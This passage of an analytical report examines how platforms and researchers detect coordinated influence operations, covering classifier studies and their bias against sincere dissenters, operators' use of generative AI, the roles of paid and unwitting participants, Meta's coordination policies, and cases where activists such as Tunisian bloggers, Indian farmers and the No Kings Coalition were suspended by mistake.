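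Luceri and colleagues mostly compared the operators with people who had used the same hashtags on the same dates, a much better comparison group than a random sample. But for the Russian operation, the genuine users came from an earlier study that had left out anyone who retweeted a troll, which removed the Americans most likely to be mistaken for Russian operatives. The researchers also trained the models on the first half of each operation and tested them on different accounts from the second half, so a model could score higher by memorizing the subjects a campaign posted about most. The best AUC, 91 percent, came from a model that saw only each user's hashtags, links and mentions.

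### The newest tests

Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, tested a newer model, gpt-oss-120B, on operations linked to Egypt, China, Iran, Russia and the UAE. The genuine accounts came from Seckin and colleagues' control collection, so they had used the same hashtags as the operators on the same days. In one version, the model judged each post separately, and an account counted as fake if the model judged most of its posts to be fake. Precision averaged 0.35 and recall 0.58.

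Precision ranged from 0.12 for the Chinese operation to 0.69 for the Egyptian one, mostly because nearly half of the accounts in the Egyptian data were fake, compared with fewer than 2 percent in the Chinese data. The likelihood ratio for a flag was about 7 in the Chinese data and only about 2.4 in the Egyptian data, so a flag was stronger evidence in the Chinese data despite the lower precision. If the model did as well in the debate with a million accounts and 200 fakes as it did on the Chinese data, it would flag about 132 of the fakes and 92,000 genuine people.

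Liu and colleagues also gave the model an account's whole timeline, including the times of its posts, and asked for one verdict. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over every possible cutoff. The model scored 0.29, and random scores would have given 0.23. A statistical model that used only the times reached 0.65. It may have benefited from the operators' accounts having several times as many posts each in the data.

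The prompt shows how an opinion can become part of the definition of a fake account. It described genuine users as discussing political topics "without endorsing or participating in an orchestrated state agenda", and operators' accounts as more "single-mindedly focused" on their campaign. Suppose a member of the peace campaign opens an account only to post about sanctions, and her own view of them matches the sanctioned government's. She would fit the description of an operator on both points, and a more capable model that followed the prompt faithfully might flag her more reliably.

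In *X-Troll*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on two Russian operations and one Chinese one. Their data had 358 troll accounts, 1,684 genuine accounts that had posted on related topics, and 2,000 random users. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.52 without examples and 0.62 with five. Their own system, trained on linguists' annotations of propaganda techniques, reached 0.72 with five examples.

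One of the techniques the system learned to look for was persistent doubt about credible sources and established facts. Dissidents often express such doubt, and sometimes they are right. Tian and colleagues published a case in which the system wrongly flagged a genuine user for ordinary geopolitical discussion, partly because of the words "human civilization".

These models are weaker than the best ones now available. A stronger model would probably read a timeline better, but it would still lack the login records. A model might help an investigator more by listing the factual claims an account makes about its owner, such as a home town, a job or a vote in the last election, so that the platform's staff could check them against technical records.

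### A war critic and an operation with the same line

The choice of genuine accounts matters because a classifier uses whatever separates the two groups it was trained on. Suppose an operation runs 1,000 accounts that all oppose a war, and researchers train a classifier on them and 1,000 random users. Five percent of random users discuss the war, and a quarter of those oppose it. The researchers then test the classifier on new accounts from the same operation and on 1,000 more random users. It flags every account from the operation and the 12 or so random users who oppose the war, so its precision is nearly 99 percent.

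The 12 people are the only real critics of the war in the sample. The classifier has learned to recognize opposition to the war, and in the test this looks like recognizing fakes. Here is the score one of those critics would receive if the researchers had chosen the genuine accounts differently, with equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts in each case.

| Genuine accounts used for training | Likelihood ratio for discussing the war | Likelihood ratio for opposing it | Combined ratio | Critic's probability of being fake |
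|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 100% / 5% = 20 | 100% / 25% = 4 | 80 | 99% |
| People who discuss the war | 1 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| People who oppose the war | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The operation's accounts would receive the same scores as the critic, so the classifier would not distinguish them. Matching the genuine accounts on topic removes the largest distortion, but the critic still scores 80 percent for her opinion alone. Only the last comparison pushes the classifier to use something other than the opinion. Most of the recent studies are in the middle row, or between it and the last row because some hashtags already express a side.

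A second test is to hold out whole campaigns from training. If a classifier has learned to recognize opposition to a particular war, it should fail on an operation that promotes a trade deal. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, trained detectors on 12 campaigns from Twitter's archive and tested them on 8 later ones. They matched the genuine accounts to each campaign by topic and posting volume. Half of the accounts in each test were fake, so random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.5.

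BERT, an older language model, was fine-tuned on the text of the posts and scored 0.88 on familiar campaigns but only 0.66 on later campaigns by the same states. It scored 0.52 on a state absent from its training data, so nearly everything it had learned was specific to the operations in that data. A detector that combined text with similarities between accounts fell only from 0.92 to 0.79. This suggests similarity between accounts carries over to new operations better than wording does, although members of a genuine campaign also resemble one another.

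Researchers can also remove the clues that are most specific to one operation. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* does this for the websites that accounts link to:

ratio for a website = (its share of the operation's links) / (its share of genuine users' links)

The method discards any website whose ratio exceeds a set limit, so the detector can't just memorize the operation's own news sites. This may also protect dissidents. If the genuine sample contains few critics of the war, the sites that critics read will also have high ratios, and the method will discard them.

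### Errors that fall on one side

Text-based detectors can also work without training on past operations, by looking for accounts whose posts are unusually similar in meaning. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested this on 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. They planted AI-written channels that spread fictional claims, so they knew which ones were fake. They set the detector to catch 80 percent of the planted channels and counted how many real ones it flagged.

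For the more active campaigns, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3 percent of the real channels. For the hardest campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6 percent, including 30 percent of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. By contrast, during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, a simpler detector that compared words flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 8 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

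The groups are small, and the researchers assigned the political labels themselves, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But they plausibly suggest that some political communities relay the same news agencies or echo the same outlets more than others do, which makes their channels resemble one another regardless of anyone's intentions. Because the two detectors erred against different groups, auditing one for viewpoint bias would reveal little about the other.

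Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated the channels with AI agents, some of which picked up the planted claims and repeated them. They argue that channels persuaded by an operation are among the most likely to be mistaken for its members. Their evidence for this is weak. In each of two runs, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 persuaded channels (73 percent), but it performed so poorly in the simulation that it flagged 54 percent of all genuine channels. The concern is still reasonable, because somebody who believes an operation's claim and repeats it will sound like the operation.

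### Changes in behavior instead of opinions

A detector can avoid judging opinions if its input leaves them out. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* represents each account's history as a string of symbols. Some symbols stand for actions, such as a post, a reply, a repost or a long pause. Others record whether a post contains text, a link, a hashtag, a picture or a mention, but not what any of them are about.

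In the version that worked best on influence operations, the software cuts the string wherever the account was silent for more than an hour. It then compares each session with the one before by compressing them, as a computer does when it shrinks a file:

distance = [C(both together) − smaller of C(first) and C(second)] / larger of C(first) and C(second)

Here C is the compressed size. The distance is near 0 if the second session repeats the first, because compressing both together takes hardly more space than compressing one, and near 1 if the sessions have nothing in common. The distances for actions and for content go into separate ten-bar histograms, and the classifier labels an account according to the labeled accounts with the most similar histograms.

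The classifier's average F1 across 32 operations was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the best of three methods based on shared reposts, shared hashtags and synchronized posting. The genuine accounts had discussed similar topics in the same periods. The classifier's lowest score was 0.71, for Qatar, and it scored 0.74 on one of the Russian operations. In the operations labeled Venezuela_4 and Uganda_2, fake and genuine accounts hardly differed in how much their actions changed. The researchers suggest that operations are harder to detect when they employ real people. The classifier still scored 0.87 on both, but it also used the content symbols and divided the histories differently from the analysis that found little difference.

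These scores are probably too high. The researchers held out one account at a time, so the training data still included the rest of its operation, whose accounts have very similar histograms. The test therefore measures how well the method finds more members of a known network. The researchers also reported the best result among ten settings of the classifier. In addition, the genuine accounts had sparser histories than the fake ones.

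Each test set had equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts. A flag had a likelihood ratio of about 8, which would make a flagged account in the million-person debate about 0.16 percent likely to be fake. The method is fairer to unpopular opinions than a text classifier, but it could still penalize people whose lives have changed. The researchers give a burst of activity after a long silence as an example of a possible sign of manipulation, but an exile whose home city has just come under attack might behave the same way.

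### What operators now automate

Nearly all the networks Meta reported in August 2026 used generative AI. A year earlier, according to Meta, only the best-resourced operators used it, and only occasionally. Both state-linked and commercial operations now use AI-generated video. Meta had not yet seen adversaries make extensive use of AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks, but it does not expect the defenders' advantage to last indefinitely.

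Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small language models on ordinary hardware can produce political messages in the voice of an invented persona with no human involvement, so even small groups could afford such an operation. The persona's design affected the output more than the model did, and personas became more ideologically rigid when they had to answer counterarguments. He suggests that this consistency could help investigators detect them. But committed campaigners are also consistent, and many become more rigid when challenged, so a detector based on consistency would first need testing on sincere campaigners.

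AI agents may not need instructions to act together. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) models influence operations run by networks of such agents. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* cites evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. Investigators have sometimes exposed human operators through their work chats, but an operation run by agents might leave none. Somebody still has to open the accounts and pay for the software, so technical and payment records should remain useful.

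### AI-written text as evidence

Even if all operations use AI, how strongly AI-written text suggests an operation depends on how many genuine people also use AI. Suppose all 200 fake accounts in the million-person debate post AI-written text, and a fifth of the genuine users do too. The likelihood ratio is 100 percent divided by 20 percent, or 5, so an account with AI-written posts has a 0.1 percent chance of being fake. If half of the genuine users write with AI, the ratio drops to 2.

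Even that assumes the moderator can reliably recognize AI-written text. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English exam. On average, the detectors labeled 61 percent of the essays as AI-generated. Newer detectors may do better, but the reason for the errors is worrying for moderation. The detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use simple wording.

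Sincere dissenters also have good reasons to use AI, openly or otherwise. According to Meta, a Pakistan-based network aimed at people in Pakistan used it to write in several languages and make its output more consistent. A genuine Balochi activist might use it the same way to reach foreign readers, and so might an exile campaigning in the language of a new country. A rule against AI-written text would be hardest on these people and would hardly affect a native speaker who agrees with the majority.

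Widespread use of AI could also make genuine people look coordinated. In the simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the agents outside any campaign all reacted to the same news through the same language model. The typical simulated channel's score for similarity to other channels was about 40 times that of the typical real channel. Real users are much more varied, but if thousands of sanctions critics asked the same few assistants to polish their posts, a detector that looks for similar meanings would be more likely to group them together.

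## Real participants, hidden organizers

Some operations include real people as well as false accounts, so a moderator can't decide what to do about a whole network just by labeling each account fake or genuine. An organizer using an invented name may recruit campaigners who sincerely believe what they post, or hire staff who don't know who is paying them. Facebook faced this problem the first time it used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior".

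### The counter-protest in Washington

On July 31, 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it had removed 8 Pages, 17 profiles and 7 Instagram accounts. More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and nearly all of them followed "Aztlan Warriors", "Black Elevation", "Mindful Being" or "Resisters". The network had spent about $11,000 on advertising and created about 30 events since May 2017.

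One of the events was "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", a protest against a white nationalist rally planned for Washington in August, a year after a counter-protester was killed at the first Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville. The people behind the "Resisters" Page created the event, then persuaded the administrators of five legitimate Pages to co-host it. The administrators posted details of transport, materials and meeting places. About 2,600 users said they were interested and more than 600 said they would attend. Facebook disabled the event, contacted the five administrators and began telling the users what had happened.

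Facebook found the network by following up old leads. An Internet Research Agency account that Facebook had disabled in 2017 had shared an event hosted by the "Resisters" Page. Another of the agency's accounts had been an administrator of the Page for seven minutes. The operators had used VPNs and internet phone services, and had paid third parties to run their ads. Facebook published much less about how it knew the profiles were false.

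The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which received the accounts' details before the announcement, pointed to phrases on the Page that a native English speaker would be unlikely to write. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* quotes "She ended the journalism" as an example. Such phrases support the other evidence but would be weak evidence on their own, because many American activists grew up speaking another language.

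The Internet Research Agency was the obvious suspect, but Facebook did not name it. Alex Stamos, then the company's chief security officer, said the technical evidence was too weak to attribute the campaign confidently. The methods resembled the agency's, but Facebook and others had described those methods publicly, so somebody else could have copied them. Authentic political groups had also interacted with the agency's content. A senior Facebook official called the seven-minute link "interesting but not determinative", according to MPR News' *Facebook says it removed pages involved in deceptive political influence campaign* (2018).

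Stamos added that Facebook could enforce its rules without knowing who was responsible. He was right about the "Resisters" Page, because its false administrators were enough to justify removing it. But his point does not settle what Facebook should have done about an event that five genuine groups were also hosting.

*Was It Racist for Facebook to Take Down a Page* (Sunshine, 2018) reported that organizers in Washington disputed Facebook's portrayal of the event as the work of "Resisters". Aaron Swartz Day's *Facebook Makes A Huge Mistake* called the removed page a genuine counter-protest page and listed its replacement. In These Times' *The Media Is Giving Facebook a Free Pass to Shut Down Activists* criticized reporters for repeating the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" without making the company define it. The magazine feared that this would cast suspicion on the movement to abolish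 the US immigration enforcement agency, a cause the removed Pages had also taken up.

DFRLab, by contrast, described "Resisters" as the primary organizer. The two accounts are compatible if the fake Page was the first to create an event and the real groups then did the local organizing. The protest didn't depend on the operators. It went ahead without the original Page, and thousands of people came to oppose a rally that drew only a few dozen.

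Facebook could have removed "Resisters" and its administrators, left the event to the five other hosts, and put a notice at the top explaining who had created it. If its software could not keep an event running without its creator, Facebook could have helped the five groups build a replacement and sent a link to everyone who had shown interest. Facebook had time to do this because it had found the first of the accounts about two weeks earlier and the protest was still ten days away. Facebook said in its announcement that Groups usually stay up when it disables their administrators. It made an exception for one Group of about 4,000 members, created by Russian government actors, to protect the members' privacy before researchers published a report on it.

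Facebook had strong reasons to take control of the event away from "Resisters" at once. People had accepted an invitation from a fake host, who could have changed the meeting place or sent the crowd misleading messages. Pages run by the Internet Research Agency had already called two opposing demonstrations outside the same Islamic center in Houston in May 2016. But these reasons don't justify taking the event away from the genuine hosts.

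A platform that measured only the accuracy of its account removals would miss this kind of mistake. All 32 removals may have been correct, and the harm to real people came entirely from the loss of the event.

### Teenagers, freelancers and researchers

The real people in the Washington case were volunteers, but those in another campaign were paid. In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA, was paying teenagers in Arizona, some of them minors, to post messages supporting Donald Trump. At least some used their own accounts. The teenagers repeatedly posted the same or similar wording and didn't disclose that they were working for anyone. Turning Point Action replied that this was sincere political activism by real people who believed what they wrote.

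The teenagers may well believe what they post, since someone who applies for such a job probably supports the candidate. But a reader who sees thirty young Arizonans making the same argument assumes that each decided to speak on their own. The undisclosed pay and shared script make that impression false even if every opinion is sincere.

The following month Facebook removed 200 Facebook accounts, 55 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts and banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm that ran the campaign. It said the firm had worked for Turning Point USA and the Inclusive Conservation Group. During the 2018 midterms, some of the accounts had posed as left-leaning users. In 2020 many used slight variations on their operators' names and did nothing on Facebook except comment for the campaign. These false and duplicate identities brought the network under the rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior.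 A teenager who posted the same script only from her own account would not clearly fall under that rule, and one requiring people to disclose paid posts would fit her conduct better. Similar questions arose over influencers paid during Romania's 2024 presidential campaign.

Rally Forge's recruits knew that they were taking part in a campaign, but most of the freelancers in the African network that Meta linked to Russia probably did not know who their client was. The freelancers described themselves as social media managers or search engine specialists, and some advertised on sites such as Upwork. They set up Pages that looked like local news outlets in countries including Mali, Nigeria and Angola. Meta inferred that they took instructions from one source because separate freelancers ran identical or nearly identical ads, often within two days of each other, and disguised words in the same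 way, such as "4ng0la" and "fr@nce".

The disguised words are also evidence about the freelancers, because somebody who writes "fr@nce" probably knows that the advertisement would otherwise fail an automated check, even if she has no idea that the money comes from Russia. Some established local media outlets had also sold space to the campaign, but accepting a paid political advertisement is much more ordinary than inventing a newspaper, as a freelancer might.

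Meta was less sure of the innocence of the Cameroonian freelancer who probably worked for RT employees, and thought this person might have known the ultimate sponsor. The freelancer also had a digital communications agency, and videos from the freelancer's two news brands sometimes featured RT employees without identifying them. Meta's caution was appropriate, because a freelancer can edit a video without recognizing the presenter.

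The employees in the third case may have done nothing wrong. In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that it calls Dark Clark. The operation ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators used an invented manager, "Mia Clark", to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

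*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and had done their research in good faith. The center's stated subject would have given them few clues, since the wider operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation.

Schools in Peru also took part without knowing it. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had sent schools a fake email from Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of reach, higher than any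 other it had disrupted.

The operators' own reports are unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet independently reported one school event they claimed. The exaggeration also weakens the evidence about who ran the operation. OpenAI saw possible links to Politology, a network descended from the operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, partly because the operators claimed some of Politology's known activities as their own. Operators who exaggerate might make such claims without any link to Politology, and OpenAI did not make a firm attribution.

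OpenAI could see the operation because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. A social media platform that examined a researcher's account would have found nothing false about it, only a real person with a real name and career sharing her own work.

### Four roles and the evidence for each

These cases involve four kinds of people. An operator runs the deception. A knowing paid participant takes money to post or promote material and helps hide the payment. An unwitting employee works for an employer whose identity is false. A sincere supporter joins because she agrees, and has no hidden employer or payment.

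| Role | Example | Evidence for the role | Action that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whoever ran "Resisters" or "Mia Clark" | Control of invented personas, shared logins, payments and instructions to others | Remove every account the operator controls, and name a sponsor only on separate evidence |
| Knowing paid participant | Rally Forge's recruits | Payment together with a script, a second account or attempts to avoid detection | Remove second accounts and undisclosed paid posts, require disclosure, and suspend people who persist |
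| Unwitting employee | The Social Research Center's researchers | A real career, a job offer or messages from the false employer, no control of the personas | Close the false organization's accounts, tell the employee, and leave her own account alone |
| Sincere supporter | The five co-hosts in Washington | A history with the cause, ties to real groups, no sign of payment or hidden direction | Explain who the organizer was, and leave accounts, posts and events up |

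Moderators can seldom tell these roles apart by reading the posts alone, because they differ in whether people are paid and what they know. Payment is easier to establish than knowledge if the platform can get the records, but it proves little by itself. Charities and trade unions pay people to post, and this isn't deceptive if readers can tell whom they work for.

A moderator can rarely prove what a person knew, so when the evidence is unclear, it is fairer to respond to what the person did. The African freelancers may have knowingly evaded Facebook's advertising rules without knowing that they worked for Russia. Meta could fairly act on the evasion without deciding whether they knew about Russia. A freelancer who had run an honest Page for the same hidden client would deserve only a warning about the client.

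How people respond when a platform tells them about the organizer also helps show whether they are sincere. The Washington groups set up a new page and carried on, as people who already wanted to protest would. Paid participants are more likely to stop when the money does. This is only a rough sign, since a volunteer may give up out of embarrassment, and a freelancer may return with a new account because she needs the income and nobody has explained why she lost the old one.

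Suppose the organizer of the peace campaign turns out to be secretly paid by the sanctioned government. She is an operator, or at least a knowing paid participant, but the other 199 members wrote their posts because they oppose the sanctions. If the platform removed the whole campaign as a foreign influence network of 200 accounts, it would be wrong about 199 of them. It could deal with the deception by removing or labeling the organizer's account and telling the members about the payments. The members could then decide whether to keep posting at seven.

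The main objection is that this rewards operators for recruiting real people, since the slogan stays up and the recruits help hide the operator. The objection has some merit, because an operator may care much more about the crowd than about its own accounts. But the crowd's opinions were never the violation, and removing recruits doesn't necessarily hurt the operator much. Meta saw the operators in Africa quickly replace managers it had removed, so the removals mostly hurt the freelancers.

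An AI moderator that can only label accounts "fake" or "genuine" can't distinguish all four roles. A more useful system would record separately whether the person is real, whether somebody paid or directed her, whether she disclosed it and whether she broke a rule herself, and would record "unknown" when it had no evidence. A system that reads only posts should record "unknown" for payment on most accounts.

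### Rules for real people who coordinate

In 2021 Facebook, which became Meta that October, wrote rules for harmful coordination that did not require fake accounts. It did so because of a gap employees had found after the attack on the US Capitol that January, when they reviewed how the company had handled "Stop the Steal", the movement that falsely claimed Trump had won the 2020 election. In an internal report that BuzzFeed News published in April, they wrote that Facebook had tools against fake networks and against individual posts that broke its rules, but little policy for a movement of real people that was harmful as a whole. They also wrote that at the time it had been hard to tell a coordinated effort to delegitimize the election from free expression by frightened and confused users.

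In September 2021 Facebook announced a policy against "coordinated social harm", meaning networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break its rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. The policy let it remove a network's core accounts, Pages and Groups or reduce their reach. Facebook first used it against about 150 accounts, Pages and Groups connected with Querdenken, a German movement opposed to COVID-19 restrictions. Facebook said that the movement was linked to violence and that this network had repeatedly broken rules on health misinformation, hate speech and incitement.

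That December, Meta added rules on brigading and mass reporting. In brigading, people work together to harass or silence someone with large numbers of posts or comments. In mass reporting, they work together to file abusive complaints so that the platform wrongly removes an account or post. Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network* describes the first case of each. An anti-vaccine movement called V_V, based in Italy and France, had flooded the posts of doctors, journalists and officials with comments and put swastikas on doctors' faces. In Vietnam, a network had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and critics of the government. Its members also copied their targets' accounts and used the copies to report the originals as impostors.

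The rule on mass reporting clearly protected dissidents here. The rule on brigading was used against people who were also dissidents, at least about vaccines, though they plainly harassed the doctors. Both networks used fake accounts, so neither case shows how the rules work when everyone involved is real.

Critics can argue that such rules cover ordinary organizing. A campaign that asks supporters to comment on a minister's post is trying to apply pressure, and the minister may well feel intimidated. A moderator must decide whether the purpose was to persuade or to silence, and will probably judge more harshly when the cause seems disreputable. Reporting raises a similar problem, since a group that asks its members to report a real death threat may produce the same burst of complaints as a malicious network. In 2020, before the new rules, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in Slate that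 coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, and that platforms had not explained where they drew the line.

Punishing a network for repeated violations also makes any mistake in the rules more serious. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed claims that the coronavirus was man-made, then stopped because the question was still open. A group organized around the claim would have looked like a network of systematic violators in April and a legitimate campaign in June. Facebook could also have removed the accounts of members who had posted nothing forbidden, if it had counted them as part of the network's core.

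Facebook's social-harm policy required repeated violations of existing rules, not just coordination, and applied to the core of a network rather than everyone who shared its views. Facebook did not ban all Querdenken content, for example. It acknowledged that it had to be careful to distinguish people who come together organically for social change from adversarial networks.

This is a reasonable answer for the social-harm policy, because it would not affect a peaceful campaign whose members break no rules. It is weaker for brigading, where two hundred individually acceptable comments can add up to a violation. Facebook's mass harassment policy, announced in October 2021, handled this better by considering who was targeted. Facebook would remove coordinated harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as government dissidents, even if no single message broke a rule, but only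 with additional information or context. For anyone else, it would remove mass harassment in private messages and in comments on personal profiles and posts.

Under that approach, the peace campaign could post two hundred comments about sanctions on the foreign ministry's Page. The same comments on the personal profile of an exile who supports the sanctions might well be harassment, particularly if her old government is looking for her. A moderator could tell these cases apart without having an opinion on the sanctions.

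## Activists removed by mistake

A fake organizer had created the Washington counter-protest event that Facebook took down in 2018. But platforms have also removed activists who belonged to no influence operation, usually while clearing out spam or pursuing someone else's network. These mistakes become public mainly when the people affected are well known or the timing is especially bad, so the documented cases are probably not typical.

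### Chinese critics before the Tiananmen anniversary

On the night of May 31, 2019, Twitter suspended many Chinese-language accounts, days before the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre on June 4. A human rights worker counted more than 100, according to The New York Times' *Twitter Takes Down Accounts of China Dissidents Ahead of Tiananmen Anniversary* (2019). Activists said there were hundreds, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. The suspended users included human rights lawyers, students, dissident writers and an activist who had helped document the disappearance of Uighurs.

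Twitter blamed its routine action against spam and inauthentic behavior, which it carried out weekly, according to CNN (2019). It apologized and said that the Chinese authorities had not reported the accounts, but it did not say what had triggered its filters. Repression may have made some accounts look suspicious. Users in China need a VPN to reach Twitter, and the police had spent months forcing people to delete their accounts, so anyone who came back would have had a new, empty one.

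The evidence is against Senator Marco Rubio's claim that Twitter had become a "Chinese govt censor". The suspensions also hit Chinese nationalists, and a weekly sweep was bound to run close to the anniversary. But users could not check Twitter's explanation, and many did not believe it was complete. Twitter said everyone affected in China should be able to recover their accounts. Yaxue Cao, who edits the website China Change, said some were still locked out a day later, during the week of the year when their subject gets the most attention.

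### Tunisian bloggers, artists and a restaurant

On May 29 and 30, 2020, Facebook disabled the accounts of more than 60 people, most of them in Tunisia, according to Access Now's *Transparency required*. They included the radio host Haythem El Mekki, the blogger Sarah Ben Hamadi, and musicians and artists. Facebook told Ben Hamadi that the decision was final and that it could not explain the decision "for security reasons". It later told The Guardian that a technical error had removed a small number of profiles.

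Facebook was removing a real operation around the same time. On June 5 it announced that it had removed 182 Facebook accounts, 446 Pages and 209 Instagram accounts that it linked to UReputation, a Tunisian public relations firm whose fake accounts posed as locals in other African countries. DFRLab published its own investigation of the firm that day. Its lead author, Andy Carvin, told Meshkal for *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists* that the innocent accounts went down at the same moment as the firm's but were not in the firm's data set. He was "almost certain it was an accident".

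El Mekki's theory was that Facebook had treated people as part of the company if they were friends with an employee, shared a Group with one or helped one run a Page. This is weak evidence, because he had partly worked it out himself and partly heard it from a source he would not name, but it fits some of the details. The four people who managed one Tunis restaurant's Page all lost their accounts at once. A DJ who lost his account said that friends of his friends had apparently worked for the company, which must be true of many people in a small music scene.

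IWatch, a Tunisian group with a direct line to Facebook as a "trusted partner", sent the company 56 requests for review. Facebook restored 28 accounts in Tunisia, 22 of them from IWatch's requests. IWatch then discovered that 13 of the people it had vouched for had worked for UReputation, and Facebook had restored none of them. So Facebook could apparently tell employees from bystanders when pressed to check, although two of Meshkal's sources said that it had restored some people linked to the firm. If each request concerned one account, another 21 people were still locked out even though IWatch had found no link between them and the firm. Having worked for the firm doesn't prove that someone ran fake accounts either, since some employees presumably did only design or accounting.

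How quickly people got their accounts back depended on whom they knew. A French journalist's account returned within five to seven minutes of his paper contacting Facebook's office in France. El Mekki got his profile back in days, but not his Page, which had about 70,000 followers. Musicians without such contacts waited much longer, and WITNESS's later *Open Letter to Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube* complained that Facebook still had not restored artists' accounts. One collective lost a Page with 14,000 subscribers a week before releasing its first record, according to ARTICLE 19's *Tunisia*. Others lost photographs of their children and dead relatives.

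Facebook also disabled the accounts of an activist, an artist and a journalist during a 2019 operation against coordinated inauthentic behavior in Egypt, according to Access Now. In September 2020 it suspended more than 200 people's accounts for several days, according to The Hill's *Facebook suspends environmental groups, enraging activists*. Many of them ran environmental and Indigenous groups that were about to protest against the investment firm KKR. Facebook again said it had made a mistake.

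### The Indian farmers' page

On the evening of December 20, 2020, Facebook removed the Page of Kisan Ekta Morcha, a collective of Indian farmers' unions protesting against new farm laws. According to Gadgets 360, the Page went down during a union leader's livestream. Facebook said that its automated systems had found "increased activity" and flagged the Page as spam, and that it restored the Page in under three hours, once it "became aware of the context". Scroll.in reported that Facebook called an account "posting over and over in quick succession" a strong sign that something was wrong, but an organization running a mass protest also posts this way.

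The farmers accused Facebook of silencing them, and they had some reason to be suspicious. The Wall Street Journal had reported that a Facebook executive in India advised against punishing ruling-party politicians for hate speech (Unnikrishnan, 2020, *Facebook Says System Flagged Kisan Ekta Morcha Page As Spam*). That report doesn't show that anyone chose to remove the farmers' Page, and the collective's Instagram account stayed up throughout. The farmers lost a live audience and one evening of publicity, though they probably gained some from the outcry.

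### No Kings, October 2026

Meta made a similar mistake with a much larger movement on October 17, 2026, when it suspended the No Kings Coalition's Instagram account. The coalition was holding nationwide demonstrations against President Trump that day and urging people to vote early. The account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and reappeared at 3:03, but its administrators could not use it until 5:41, according to the coalition's letter to Mark Zuckerberg (No Kings Coalition, 2026).

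That evening Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently could trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone said instead that Meta's security systems had detected a tool from Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the normal rate, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Reading quickly with software may break a platform's rules on scraping, but it doesn't deceive followers about who runs an account.

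Meta said an automated review found the mistake about an hour after the suspension. That is a good sign for the software, but the administrators waited roughly another three hours for access.

Fourteen state attorneys general and five senators demanded explanations for the No Kings suspension. According to IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026), nobody has shown that Meta targeted the group for its views. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, is more suspicious and lists other "errors" that hurt Trump's critics, including the September suspension of Albanian groups protesting against Jared Kushner's planned resort. Because the list covers only Trump's critics, it can't show whether his supporters suffered fewer mistakes. Ten days after the No Kings suspension, Instagram suspended an account that the Florida Senate candidate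 Angie Nixon used to reach Latino voters. According to Carbonaro's *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (2026), the account went down in the middle of a rally, and Instagram cited "account integrity". The account was back by the next morning.

### Why protests set off the filters

A filter that looks for unusual activity compares it with a baseline drawn mostly from ordinary days. A protest changes several of the things the filter measures at once. Followers arrive suddenly, supporters open new accounts to take part, and organizers hand out a text to copy. Volunteers may share an office connection or a phone, or run one Page together, which in Tunisia was apparently enough to get the accounts of a restaurant's staff removed. Facebook told Scroll.in that repeatedly posting the same content, mismatched locations and frequent name changes could all get an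 account flagged for inauthentic behavior.

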